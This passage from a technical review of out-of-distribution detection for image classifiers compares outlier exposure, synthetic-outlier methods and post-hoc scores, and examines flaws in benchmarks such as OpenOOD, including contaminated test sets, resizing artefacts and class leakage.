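Liu and colleagues compared the two methods using the same Tiny Images outliers and training schedule. The figures are averages over six datasets, most of them far-OOD, and use this reference's definition of FPR@95.

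| Method | CIFAR-10: FPR@95 / AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100: FPR@95 / AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy score, no fine-tuning | 33.0 / 91.9 | 5.16 | 73.6 / 79.6 | 24.04 |
| OE | 8.5 / 98.3 | 5.32 | 58.1 / 85.2 | 24.30 |
| Energy margins | 3.3 / 98.9 | 4.87 | 47.6 / 88.5 | 24.58 |

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network once, with one random seed, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC rose from 87% to 94%. That is a large gain on a near-OOD test, but the outliers used for fine-tuning came from Tiny Images, the same source as CIFAR-100. The researchers removed the CIFAR-100 photographs from the outliers, but other pictures of the same classes may have remained.

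The CIFAR-100 averages combine very different results on individual test sets. On house numbers, the energy margins cut FPR@95 from OE's 65.9% to 29.0%. On LSUN scenes shrunk to CIFAR size, training with the energy margins on millions of web pictures still left FPR@95 at 64.8%. The Mahalanobis distance reached 21.2% on those scenes using the features of the original network, which was trained without outliers.

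### A sense of the unfamiliar, or one boundary

A network trained with outlier examples might learn more accurately where its known classes end, which should help with any new input. Or it might learn only to tell the known classes from the outliers used in training, in which case the benefit should fade as test inputs become less like those outliers.

The 2018 results offer some support for the first reading. The outliers used to train the house-number classifier were all natural photographs, yet it became better at flagging emojis and photographed letters. The improvement could only be small, however, because plain MSP already had an AUROC of 96% on emojis and 98% on letters.

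Zhang and colleagues made the test stricter in OpenOOD v1.5 by choosing training outliers whose classes do not occur in the OOD test sets. The two CIFAR benchmarks use TIN-597, a set of 597 ImageNet classes, as outliers. ImageNet-200 uses 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 800 as outliers. The table gives AUROC, averaged over three training runs.

| Benchmark | MSP, near / far (%) | OE, near / far (%) | Accuracy, standard → OE (%) |
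| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 94.82 / 96.00 | 95.06 → 94.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 88.30 / 81.41 | 77.25 → 76.84 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 84.84 / 89.02 | 86.37 → 85.82 |

OE has the best near-OOD result of any method in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 comparisons. On CIFAR-100, it gained 8 points for near-OOD inputs and under 4 for far-OOD ones, although one would expect the opposite if near inputs were simply harder. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between TIN-597 and TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The other is CIFAR-10, on which Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no gain. If OE again gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10, the 8-point average implies a gain of about 16 points on TinyImageNet.

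On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure (OE) gained 1.5 points on near-OOD inputs and lost 1.1 on far-OOD ones. ASH, which only reshapes the features of an ordinary network, did better than OE on the same far-OOD inputs, reaching 93.9%. On CIFAR-100, the relative Mahalanobis distance also did better than OE at far-OOD detection, with 82.9%. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier training on the full ImageNet-1K. They found it hard to collect outliers that avoid the test classes, and knew of no outlier-training method that had succeeded on that dataset.

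These results mostly favour the second reading, but the CIFAR-10 network still improved by 5 points on the far-OOD sets as a group, even though TIN-597 contains no house numbers or handwritten digits.

### How few outliers are enough

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that a network often needs few outliers in training, even though learning a boundary might seem to require them on every side. They studied anomaly detection, treating one class, such as "airplane", as normal and every other class as anomalous. They trained an ordinary two-way classifier to separate the normal images from random photographs. On ImageNet-30, a benchmark of 30 ImageNet classes, about 256 random photographs were enough to beat the best earlier method trained from scratch, which had an AUROC of 91.6%. With the full outlier set, the classifier reached 97.7%.

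Liznerski and colleagues also tried training with a single outlier. On ten ImageNet classes, the best outlier gave an AUROC of 79.3% with a method that also pulls the normal images towards a common point. The worst gave the two-way classifier 26.3%, far below chance. They found these images with an evolutionary search that used the test results, so 79.3% is a sign of how much one image can help, but an operator could not expect to match it. The worst outliers often had colours similar to those of the normal images, which is a reason not to assume that the nearest outlier is always the most useful.

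Detecting outliers is harder when there are many known classes. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the benchmark, so that all classes but one counted as normal, they needed more outliers to get good results. A few hundred random photographs can train a network to tell airplanes from other objects, but they were of little use where the anomalies were subtle. On a set of manufacturing defects, such as damaged screws, their two methods reached 66% and about 70%, while the best existing method scored around 99%. Changing the number of outliers made little difference, so adding more random photographs apparently would not help.

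### Bottles, hamsters and blurred pictures

A more direct remedy is to add an extra class for "none of these" and train it on the outliers. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. When tested on the other CIFAR-100 classes, the network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to compare the class names, and found that the extra class worked only for classes whose names were similar to those of the training outliers.

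Training with more than two outlier classes might well have helped the network detect the hamsters, since the 2018 experiments showed that variety helps. Some of the added pictures would have to teach the network the difference between a porcupine and other small furry animals, which more buildings and cups would not do. Hendrycks and colleagues had also tried an extra class and found that, even with OE, it did less well than the uniform target. Li and colleagues think the uniform target doesn't really solve the problem either, since the network still has only the known classes to choose from.

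Their other experiment measured how OE affects a classifier on images it should accept. They trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with TIN-597 as outliers. OE improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, though not on MNIST's handwritten digits. On images under covariate shift, it cut accuracy by over 10% across the datasets they tried. A network that has learned to flatten its logits for many kinds of unfamiliar images probably also flattens them for a known object in an unfamiliar style, so small differences between logits decide the label.

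Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of 0.4 points with the same outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues saw an improvement when training from scratch on Tiny Images. Different training recipes may explain the disagreement. Even if the loss on ordinary images is small, the loss on altered images could be large, but neither of the other two papers reports the accuracy of its OE networks on altered images.

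The 2018 text results show a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their film-review classifier on IMDB, another collection of film reviews. The AUROC was 54% with MSP, close to chance, and 86% with OE. This increase counts as a success in their tables, but the IMDB reviews differ from the training data only by covariate shift, so OE had taught the detector to reject reviews that the classifier could have labelled.

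### Synthetic outliers

Real outliers are difficult to choose, so some methods synthesise outliers from the ID data. VOS (2022) generates them in the network's feature space instead of as images. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its near-OOD AUROC was 87.7% on CIFAR-10, 80.9% on CIFAR-100 and 82.5% on ImageNet-200, almost the same as the plain energy score on an ordinary network (87.6%, 80.9% and 82.5%). NPOS, which also synthesises outliers, reached 94.5% on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200, better than ASH, but only 79.4% on near-OOD inputs, worse than MSP.

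*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) is designed specifically to detect new classes that resemble the known ones. It relies on neural collapse, in which the class means end up equally far from a common centre.

1. Train the classifier normally until its features are close to this state, and record the centre and the typical distance r of ID features from it.
2. Take the features of two images from different classes and mix them, h = w·h₁ + (1 − w)·h₂, with a random weight w between 0 and 1. Treat the mixture as an outlier.
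3. Continue training with an added module, the radius head, which learns to place mixtures at distances shorter than r. A further term discourages mixtures from pointing in the same direction as any class's weights.
4. Discard the radius head and score inputs with MSP or another standard score.

The geometry makes the third step fairly easy. With ten collapsed classes, the midpoint of two means lies 2r/3 from the centre, and a mixture of 90% of one mean and 10% of another lies about 0.89r from it. So mixtures are already closer to the centre than real ID features before the radius head is trained.

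Wang and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, BootOOD beat post-hoc scores and other training methods that use no real outliers. They also report that it was competitive with OE and kept or improved accuracy. If so, it avoids the accuracy loss that Li and colleagues found on ordinary images, but this doesn't establish its accuracy under covariate shift.

Wang and colleagues argue that near-OOD inputs lie in the sparse region between the known classes, where mixtures of those classes' features also lie. They cite work on training networks with mixtures of known classes in support. However, a mixture of cat and truck features need not correspond to any photograph, and the features of a new class such as wolf need not fall between those of dog and another known class.

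In the two-feature example from the previous section, with class means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), mixing the means yields only points on the line between them. These include the novel input at (0, 0), which the Mahalanobis distance could already detect to some extent. The novel input at (3, 0) has the features of a typical known image, so an outlier placed there would teach the network to reject the known class as well. Synthetic outliers can help with such an input only if training on them changes the features to represent what distinguishes the novel class from the known one, and mixtures of known classes contain no examples of that difference.

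## How the benchmarks are built and where they go wrong

Every AUROC and FPR@95 in the earlier sections depends on which images researchers used as out-of-distribution inputs. They can't draw a representative sample of everything a classifier might be given, so they pair one dataset of known classes with a few other existing datasets. Some of those datasets turned out to contain known classes. In other cases, researchers had already used the same images to set up the detector.

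### From CIFAR pairs to OpenOOD

Benchmarks usually treat a whole labelled dataset as in-distribution (ID). The classifier learns from its training images, its test images are the ID inputs, and the out-of-distribution inputs come from datasets that share none of its classes. Open-set recognition researchers instead split a single dataset by class, for example training on six CIFAR-10 classes and testing on the other four. The known and unknown images then come from the same source and differ mainly in content. Zhang and colleagues object that splitting leaves too few known and unknown classes to represent real use.

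Liang and colleagues assembled an influential set of CIFAR pairs to test ODIN. They made two OOD sets from TinyImageNet and two from LSUN, in each case one by cropping random 32 × 32 patches and the other by shrinking whole pictures to that size. They also generated images of Gaussian and uniform noise. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reused these sets and added a pooled test that applied one threshold to all the photographs. This matches deployment, where unfamiliar images don't arrive sorted by source.

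By 2022, comparisons between methods had become hard to trust. *OpenOOD* reported that some papers included only datasets on which their methods did well, that prepared images differed from paper to paper, and that scores on some benchmarks already exceeded 99%. It put 35 methods into one codebase with nine benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection. It also removed overlapping images, such as 1,207 TinyImageNet pictures that show CIFAR-10 classes.

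Even after a common benchmark was released, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent choice of test sets when they reviewed more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition for version 1.5. The table gives three of their four standard benchmarks. The fourth uses 200 ImageNet classes as ID data, with the same OOD sets as ImageNet-1K.

| Known classes | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Validation outliers |
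| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 held-out classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | The same 1,000 images |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 held-out OpenImage-O images |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Textures shows surfaces with patterns such as stripes or bubbles. The CIFAR benchmarks set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 in-distribution test images for validation, and the ImageNet benchmark sets aside 5,000 of 50,000.

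Zhang and colleagues also built "full-spectrum" versions of the two ImageNet benchmarks, which add covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID side: blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, drawings and other styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. A detector must accept a blurred photograph of a dog and still reject an animal from an unknown class. On ImageNet-1K, MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than 10 points. A detector can therefore score well on the standard benchmark and still reject many images that the classifier should handle.

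### Tuning on the test outliers

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images from the same source as the OOD test images, and Lee and colleagues did the same with the layered Mahalanobis score. Few operators would have images in advance from the source of the OOD inputs their classifier will receive.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how much this kind of test flatters a detector. Their protocol, OD-test, uses three datasets:

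1. Train the classifier, or whatever model the method needs, on the source dataset.
2. Choose the method's settings and threshold with the help of a second dataset, which supplies example outliers.
3. Measure accuracy on a half-and-half mix of source test images and images from a third dataset.

They repeated this for all 308 compatible triples of datasets and compared the averages with results from ordinary two-dataset tests on 46 pairs. The datasets ranged from handwritten digits to STL-10, a collection of 96 × 96-pixel photographs.

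The clearest result came from an ordinary two-way classifier trained to tell the source images from the example outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its accuracy on the third dataset averaged 68%, where guessing gives 50%. In general, the more freedom a method had to adapt to the example outliers, the more the two-dataset test overstated its accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. A detector that compared raw pixels with the nearest training image beat a threshold on the top softmax probability, which suggests that the softmax baseline was weak here.

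OD-test is harsher than AUROC because the threshold also comes from the example outliers. Suppose all ID images score above 0.9 and all the example outliers score about 0.3, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them perfectly. If the images in the third dataset all score 0.7, the detector accepts all of them and its accuracy is 50%, although the AUROC is 100%. An operator who sets the threshold from ID images alone would avoid this error. Some of the drop that Shafaei and colleagues measured may therefore come from misplaced thresholds rather than poor rankings.

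Zhang and colleagues address the tuning problem with the validation outliers in the table. For each method, they choose the settings with the best AUROC on the validation images and use them in the final test. The validation classes never appear in the OOD test sets. But in each benchmark the validation images share a source with one of the test sets, whereas Shafaei and colleagues wanted the second and third datasets to have no similarity.

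### Artefacts in shrunken images

The second problem with the early CIFAR pairs was noise from image resizing. According to *CSI* (2020), the shrunken LSUN and ImageNet photographs contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing step, and a simple score detects them surprisingly well. A detector can therefore succeed by responding to the noise, without distinguishing a bedroom from a frog.

The likely cause is nearest-neighbour interpolation, a quick way to shrink images. To turn a 256 × 256 picture into a 32 × 32 one, it keeps only one pixel from each 8 × 8 block. Smooth edges become jagged and fine patterns turn into speckle. These defects are less pronounced in CIFAR images. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shrank the same LSUN photographs with several interpolation methods and ran leading detectors on each version. The results varied widely, with unusually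 low FPR@95 on the nearest-neighbour version, the one most like the standard shrunken LSUN set.

Resizing artefacts cast doubt on some older comparisons, such as the Mahalanobis distance's large lead over outlier training on shrunken LSUN scenes. A score that picks up low-level pixel patterns would benefit most from these artefacts, so the lead may come more from the resizing than from the content of the scenes.

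*CSI* used a standard resizing function to make replacements for the old shrunken LSUN and ImageNet sets. Each new set has 10,000 images, and the ImageNet one leaves out classes such as "airliner" and "ambulance", which overlap with CIFAR-10's airplanes and automobiles. Zhang and colleagues dropped the old sets from OpenOOD.

### Known objects among the unfamiliar images

ImageNet-1K covers so many everyday things that photographs from other datasets often contain one of its 1,000 classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts how many of 400 random images from each of twelve OOD sets contain an ImageNet object.

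| OOD set for ImageNet-1K | Images with a known object (%) | Place in OpenOOD's ImageNet tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5 | None |
| Species | 57.0 | Near in the first version |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | None |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | Near in v1.5 |
| COOD | 38.2 | None |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 | None |
| 360 classes from an older ImageNet | 26.9 | None |
| Textures | 25.6 | Far in both versions |
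| Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0 | None |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | Near in the first version |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | Near in the first version, far in v1.5 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | Near in the first version, far in v1.5 |

Some errors are overlaps between whole classes, as when Places includes "hayfield" and ImageNet includes "hay". The rest are images that happen to contain a known object, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures or a plate next to a table knife. *OpenOOD* had described its Species and ImageNet-O images as carefully curated to exclude known classes, so such a description doesn't guarantee that a dataset is free of them.

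A better classifier can score worse on an OOD benchmark because it recognises known objects in the background of OOD images. One of the OOD images shows a flying fox, which is a new class, with oranges, a known class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, and its top probability was high enough for the detector to accept the image, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a correct rejection.

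Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the images containing known objects from four of the sets and tested the same vision transformer again. FPR@95 fell for both MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, in some cases by more than half. The Mahalanobis distance improved more on every set (by 33.2% on Species against 25.6% for MSP, and by 26.3% on Places against 19.6%), so contamination had made the difference between the methods look smaller than it was. With one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained known objects.

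The known objects in SSB-hard, which v1.5 still uses, worsen the measured results of even a perfect detector. Suppose such a detector gives the 41.6% of images with known objects the same distribution of scores as ordinary ID images, and ranks all the others below every ID image. At the usual threshold it accepts 95% of the images with known objects, so its measured FPR@95 is about 40%. Its AUROC is 58.4% plus half of 41.6%, or about 79%.

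Some detectors do better, such as CORE, which reaches 83.1% on a Swin-B. If the contamination rate holds for the whole set, a detector can exceed 79% only by scoring pictures with known objects as less familiar than ordinary ID images. That might be reasonable when the object is half-hidden in the background, but it would be a mistake in practice when the object is clearly visible.

### NINCO and its hand-checked images

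Bitterwolf and colleagues offer NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a repair. They argue that no automatic filter can build a set that is both clean and challenging, because the filter would first have to solve the detection problem. So they chose candidate classes, mostly from the Species dataset, and inspected every image themselves. They displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions as a reminder of ImageNet's thousand classes, and they discarded every ambiguous image.

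An ImageNet class comes with several keywords, and many of its images fit only one of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore excluded anything that matched any keyword from their out-of-distribution set. They left out the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has a class with the keyword "orangutan", even though the Latin name listed beside it refers only to the Bornean species. They accepted the northern elephant seal because it has no external ears and so isn't a sea lion. The finished set has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

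The classes are not a random sample, so an average over them does not predict the FPR@95 on other data. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting each class separately. Their best detector, the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, did well on many classes but accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. Across the networks they tried, only the relative Mahalanobis distance and a cosine-similarity score improved on MSP fairly consistently.

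"In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation" also includes 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or grey ones, to check for more basic failures. A detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. ViM and both Mahalanobis distances each failed more than one set on at least 21 of the 26 networks, even though they were among the better methods on photographs. This weakness matters in practice because a camera fault can produce a black image.

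NINCO is small. ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-curated alternative, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Zhang and colleagues adopted NINCO in OpenOOD v1.5 but kept SSB-hard beside it and Textures as a far-OOD set.

### Sorting by content or by difficulty

For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sort the OOD sets by what the images show. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet count as near to CIFAR-10 because all three contain objects. The far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. Near sets chosen this way are not always harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, MSP's AUROC is 2.5 points higher on the near sets than on the far ones.

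The same rule is hard to apply to ImageNet-1K because its classes already range from dog breeds to kitchen tools. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how well detectors did on each OOD set and called the harder sets near. They then cite the often large AUROC gap between the near and far sets as a sign that the two groups differ in difficulty, but sorting the sets by difficulty guarantees such a gap. MSP's AUROC of 76.0% on the near sets and 85.2% on the far sets is therefore not enough to show that resemblance to the known classes makes detection harder.

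*OpenOOD* classed iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD, but v1.5 moved them to far-OOD. A result for "near-OOD on ImageNet" can therefore refer to quite different images depending on the version.

Contamination can also cause a test set to be classed as near-distribution, because known objects among its images lower the benchmark score of any detector that recognises them. This probably doesn't fully explain why ImageNet's near-distribution sets are hard. NINCO was manually checked for known objects and is still hard, and SSB-hard's classes were chosen by their distance from ImageNet's classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree by meaning. There is therefore some reason to call both sets near-distribution that doesn't depend on detectors' scores.

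### Training outliers from the test classes

In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers for outlier exposure and similar methods shared classes with the OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues say that this overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification without being noticed. For example, if a network has been trained to give uncertain predictions on bottles, testing it on other bottles only shows that it can recognise bottles.

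The effect can be large. In an experiment by Shafaei and colleagues, a two-way classifier fell from nearly perfect to 68% when the outliers changed. Despite the overlap, the first version of *OpenOOD* concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary or needed further study. The advantage was probably smaller there than one would expect, or the methods may have been poorly tuned.

Zhang and colleagues built TIN-597, the replacement outlier set for CIFAR, by taking the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in TinyImageNet and using WordNet to remove 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. Excluding the TinyImageNet classes keeps a network from training on the test classes, but the OE results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the outliers still resemble the TinyImageNet test images.

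### A trained class in the role of a new one

The "new" class in a benchmark can also be one that the classifier learned, which is a much cruder error. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes such a case in a collection of scanned documents. The detector switched off random parts of a transformer, recorded how the document's features changed, and computed a Mahalanobis distance from the results. Its AUROC for the class "memo" was 32.6%, so it usually ranked memos as more familiar than the ID documents.

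The network had trained on memos, and the detector's estimate of normal data included them, so a low unfamiliarity score was correct. When Balachandran deleted memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC for memos rose to 91.1%. Replacing memos with advertisements, which the original network had never seen, gave 93.6% without retraining. Balachandran trained 35 networks to check the correction, 20 on documents and 15 on newsgroup texts.

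Balachandran turned the pattern into a test for other benchmarks. It needs the stored features but no retraining of the network:

1. Train a simple linear classifier, with labels, to tell the suspect class from the ID data. This is an oracle probe, and its AUROC measures whether the features distinguish the two at all.
2. Fit the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour detector on the ID features only, and take the better AUROC of the two.
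3. Suspect a leak if the probe reaches at least 95% and the better detector stays below 65%.

The reasoning is that a network learns to separate the classes it trains on, so the probe should find a trained class easily, while a detector fitted to data that include the class should not flag it. A new class that is merely hard to detect should also be hard for the probe. Among the newsgroup texts, for example, the three detectors in the comparison scored between 51% and 60% on posts about Mac hardware, and the probe reached only 88%.

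To validate the test, Balachandran created 20 leaks and 32 clean cases using four image networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test detected 18 of the leaks and raised one false alarm. Both misses involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", whose features seem to lie far enough from the rest to look slightly unfamiliar even to a detector fitted on them. The false alarm was for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, one of the standard near-OOD pairs. The probe reached 95.3% and the better detector 63.5%, both just past the limits.

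A second, more reliable check was to refit the detector without the suspect class. If that class was in the training data, the AUROC should rise sharply. In the 20 leaks, the better detector's AUROC was between 25% and 78% before the refit and between 81% and 100% after it. None of the refitted cases triggered the test.

Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs, such as CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and it flagged only the same CIFAR-100 pair. This supports the claim that false alarms are rare. The result doesn't show how many leaks the test would catch in published benchmarks, because pairs drawn from different datasets are unlikely to contain any.

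The test's main weakness is its performance on the memo leak, the case that prompted the study. Balachandran recommends running the test on the network's ordinary penultimate features, but there it flagged the leak in only two of five training runs. It was decisive only on the original detector's features, where the refit check gave false alarms for three of five clean classes. The 52 validation cases also come from just four networks and are not independent. Where the training classes are published, comparing two lists of names is a quicker way to find such a leak, so the test is more useful when the lists are missing or use different names for the same thing.

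*Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a diagnostic for a related problem in anomaly detection, in a setup where one class of a dataset is treated as the anomaly and the other nine together as normal. The anomalous class is absent from training, but it can lie in the middle of the normal data, and its images may then look more typical than many normal ones.

For each image, their diagnostic computes the share of nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. The leakage index is the average of this share over all images. In a dataset with ten equally large classes, an index near 0% means that each class forms its own clump, and one near 90% means that neighbours are effectively random. They computed the index on raw pixels and on the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink and rebuild images. The last column gives the share of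 cases in which a held-out class scored below chance, averaged over three common detectors.

| Dataset | Representation | Leakage index (%) | Held-out classes below 50% AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 24 | 3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Autoencoder | 23 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 76 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 79 | 50 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | Pixels | 78 | 43 |
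| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | Autoencoder | 84 | 50 |

Reversing the score would help the classes below 50% but hurt those above it, and an operator doesn't know in advance which kind of anomaly will turn up. The index separates Fashion-MNIST from the two harder datasets, but it doesn't explain the difference within Fashion-MNIST, where the autoencoder produced many more inversions at almost the same leakage. Three datasets are also few for a general claim.

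The two diagnostics respond to different faults. Balachandran ran a version of the leakage index on the 52 validation cases, and it separated leaks from clean cases with an AUROC of 52%, about the same as guessing. When the network has trained on a class, that class's samples cluster tightly in the penultimate features. Most of their neighbours then share their label, so the index stays low. It averaged 8.7% for the leaks and 9.4% for the clean cases. The index of Ascárate and colleagues was meant for classes that overlap with the normal data, and it is little help in detecting a class that is cleanly separate but was in the training set.

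## Detection of classes that resemble the known ones

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested the main post-hoc scores on the same trained networks and the same test images, so near-OOD and far-OOD detection can be compared directly. Their results predate the newest scores. The table gives AUROC (%) on two of their benchmarks. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet-1K figures come from one ResNet-50.

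| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 87.96 | 74.75 | 89.47 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
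| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats MSP by 10.5 AUROC points on the far sets but only 2.2 on the near ones. MSP puts about 15% of the far pairs (one ID image and one OOD image) in the wrong order, and ASH removes about 70% of those errors. On the near sets, MSP gets 24% of pairs wrong, and ASH removes less than 10% of those errors.

The plain Mahalanobis distance does little better than chance on ImageNet's near sets, at 55.44%. Subtracting the distance to the global Gaussian raises this by more than 20 points, but the result is only one point above MSP's.

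No score leads on every dataset. Nearest neighbours rank first on CIFAR-10 but second to last on ImageNet's near sets, while ASH ranks first on ImageNet and last on CIFAR-10. Only the relative Mahalanobis distance beats MSP in all four columns, by at most 1.8 points.

On CIFAR-100, resemblance doesn't always make detection harder.

| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 80.27 | 77.76 |
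| ODIN | 79.90 | 79.28 |
| Energy | 80.91 | 79.77 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.69 | 69.39 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.15 | 82.92 |

The three logit-based scores detect the near sets slightly better than the far sets, while the two distance scores detect the far sets better. Perhaps the features of house numbers and textures are unusual, but the last layer discards much of what makes them unusual. The nearest-neighbour score, which also measures distance, reaches 82.40% on the far sets, well above MSP.

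Zhang and colleagues found that scores which do better on ImageNet's far sets also tend to do better on its near sets, but by a smaller margin. They suggest that near-OOD detection is harder and that researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data. Their best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K came from applying an existing score, ASH, to a network trained with AugMix, which feeds the classifier altered versions of its training images. This raised ASH from 78.17% to 82.16%, nearly twice ASH's gain over MSP on the ordinary network. They suspect that varied training images make the network rely less on incidental patterns that unfamiliar images can also contain.

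### Figures from 2026

Newer scores improve on these results, according to the papers that proposed them. Kim and Yoon tested their MahaVar score on the same ImageNet test sets, averaging over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B. The next table gives the AUROCs (%) they reported, with the three far sets averaged into one column. GEN, which earlier sections did not cover, measures how evenly an image's largest class probabilities are spread.

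| Score | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Mean of the three far sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 70.8 | 78.8 | 84.7 |
| GEN | 72.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| ReAct | 68.3 | 79.1 | 88.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 66.3 | 81.0 | 89.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 71.5 | 85.6 | 93.9 |
| MahaVar | 73.0 | 86.9 | 94.4 |

MahaVar leads MSP by 9.7 points on the far sets, 8.1 on NINCO and 2.2 on SSB-hard. On NINCO, whose images people checked by hand, the newer distance scores clearly improve on MSP, although MahaVar still accepts 59% of the images at the usual threshold. On SSB-hard, eight years of work since the first Mahalanobis detector have brought almost no improvement over MSP. The test set is probably part of the reason, since about two fifths of its images contain a known object.

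With a Swin-B, Yang and colleagues' CORE score reaches 83.1% on SSB-hard and the energy score reaches 79.1%. Both are above the averages in the table, so most of the advantage probably comes from the network.

### How near is near?

"Near" and "far" are crude labels for whole datasets. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a number instead, the confusion log probability (CLP). It measures how often a classifier that has learned both the known and the new classes mixes them up:

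1. Train classifiers, with labels, on the known and the new classes together.
2. For each test image of a new class, add up the probability that the classifiers give to the known classes.
3. Average this sum over the images and take the logarithm.

If images of a new class are given a 10% probability of belonging to the known classes, their confusion log probability (CLP) is log 0.1, or −2.3. At 0.1%, it is −6.9. Winkens and colleagues computed the CLP of every CIFAR-100 class with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, and got values from about −7 to about −1. Leopards are close to CIFAR-10, which includes cats and dogs, while oranges and oak trees have no similar class there.

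CLP can rank individual classes, and it doesn't use the score under test, so it avoids the circularity of calling a set "near" because detectors did badly on it. But it needs labelled images of the new classes, so it can be used to grade benchmarks but not on live traffic. Known objects in the background of the OOD images would presumably raise CLP too.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measure nearness without training on the new classes. They pass the ID and OOD images through CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and compute four distances between the two sets. Two of the distances compare whole datasets, one uses the average image of each known class, and one uses the class names. A clustering algorithm then sorts the OOD sets into near, mid and far.

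Three versions of CLIP ordered the datasets similarly on every distance except the one based on class names. The sorting placed SVHN, a set of house-number images that is a standard far-OOD test for CIFAR classifiers, in the "mid" group for those classifiers and in the "far" group for a TinyImageNet classifier. How near a dataset is depends on the dataset it is compared with and on the features used to measure the distance.

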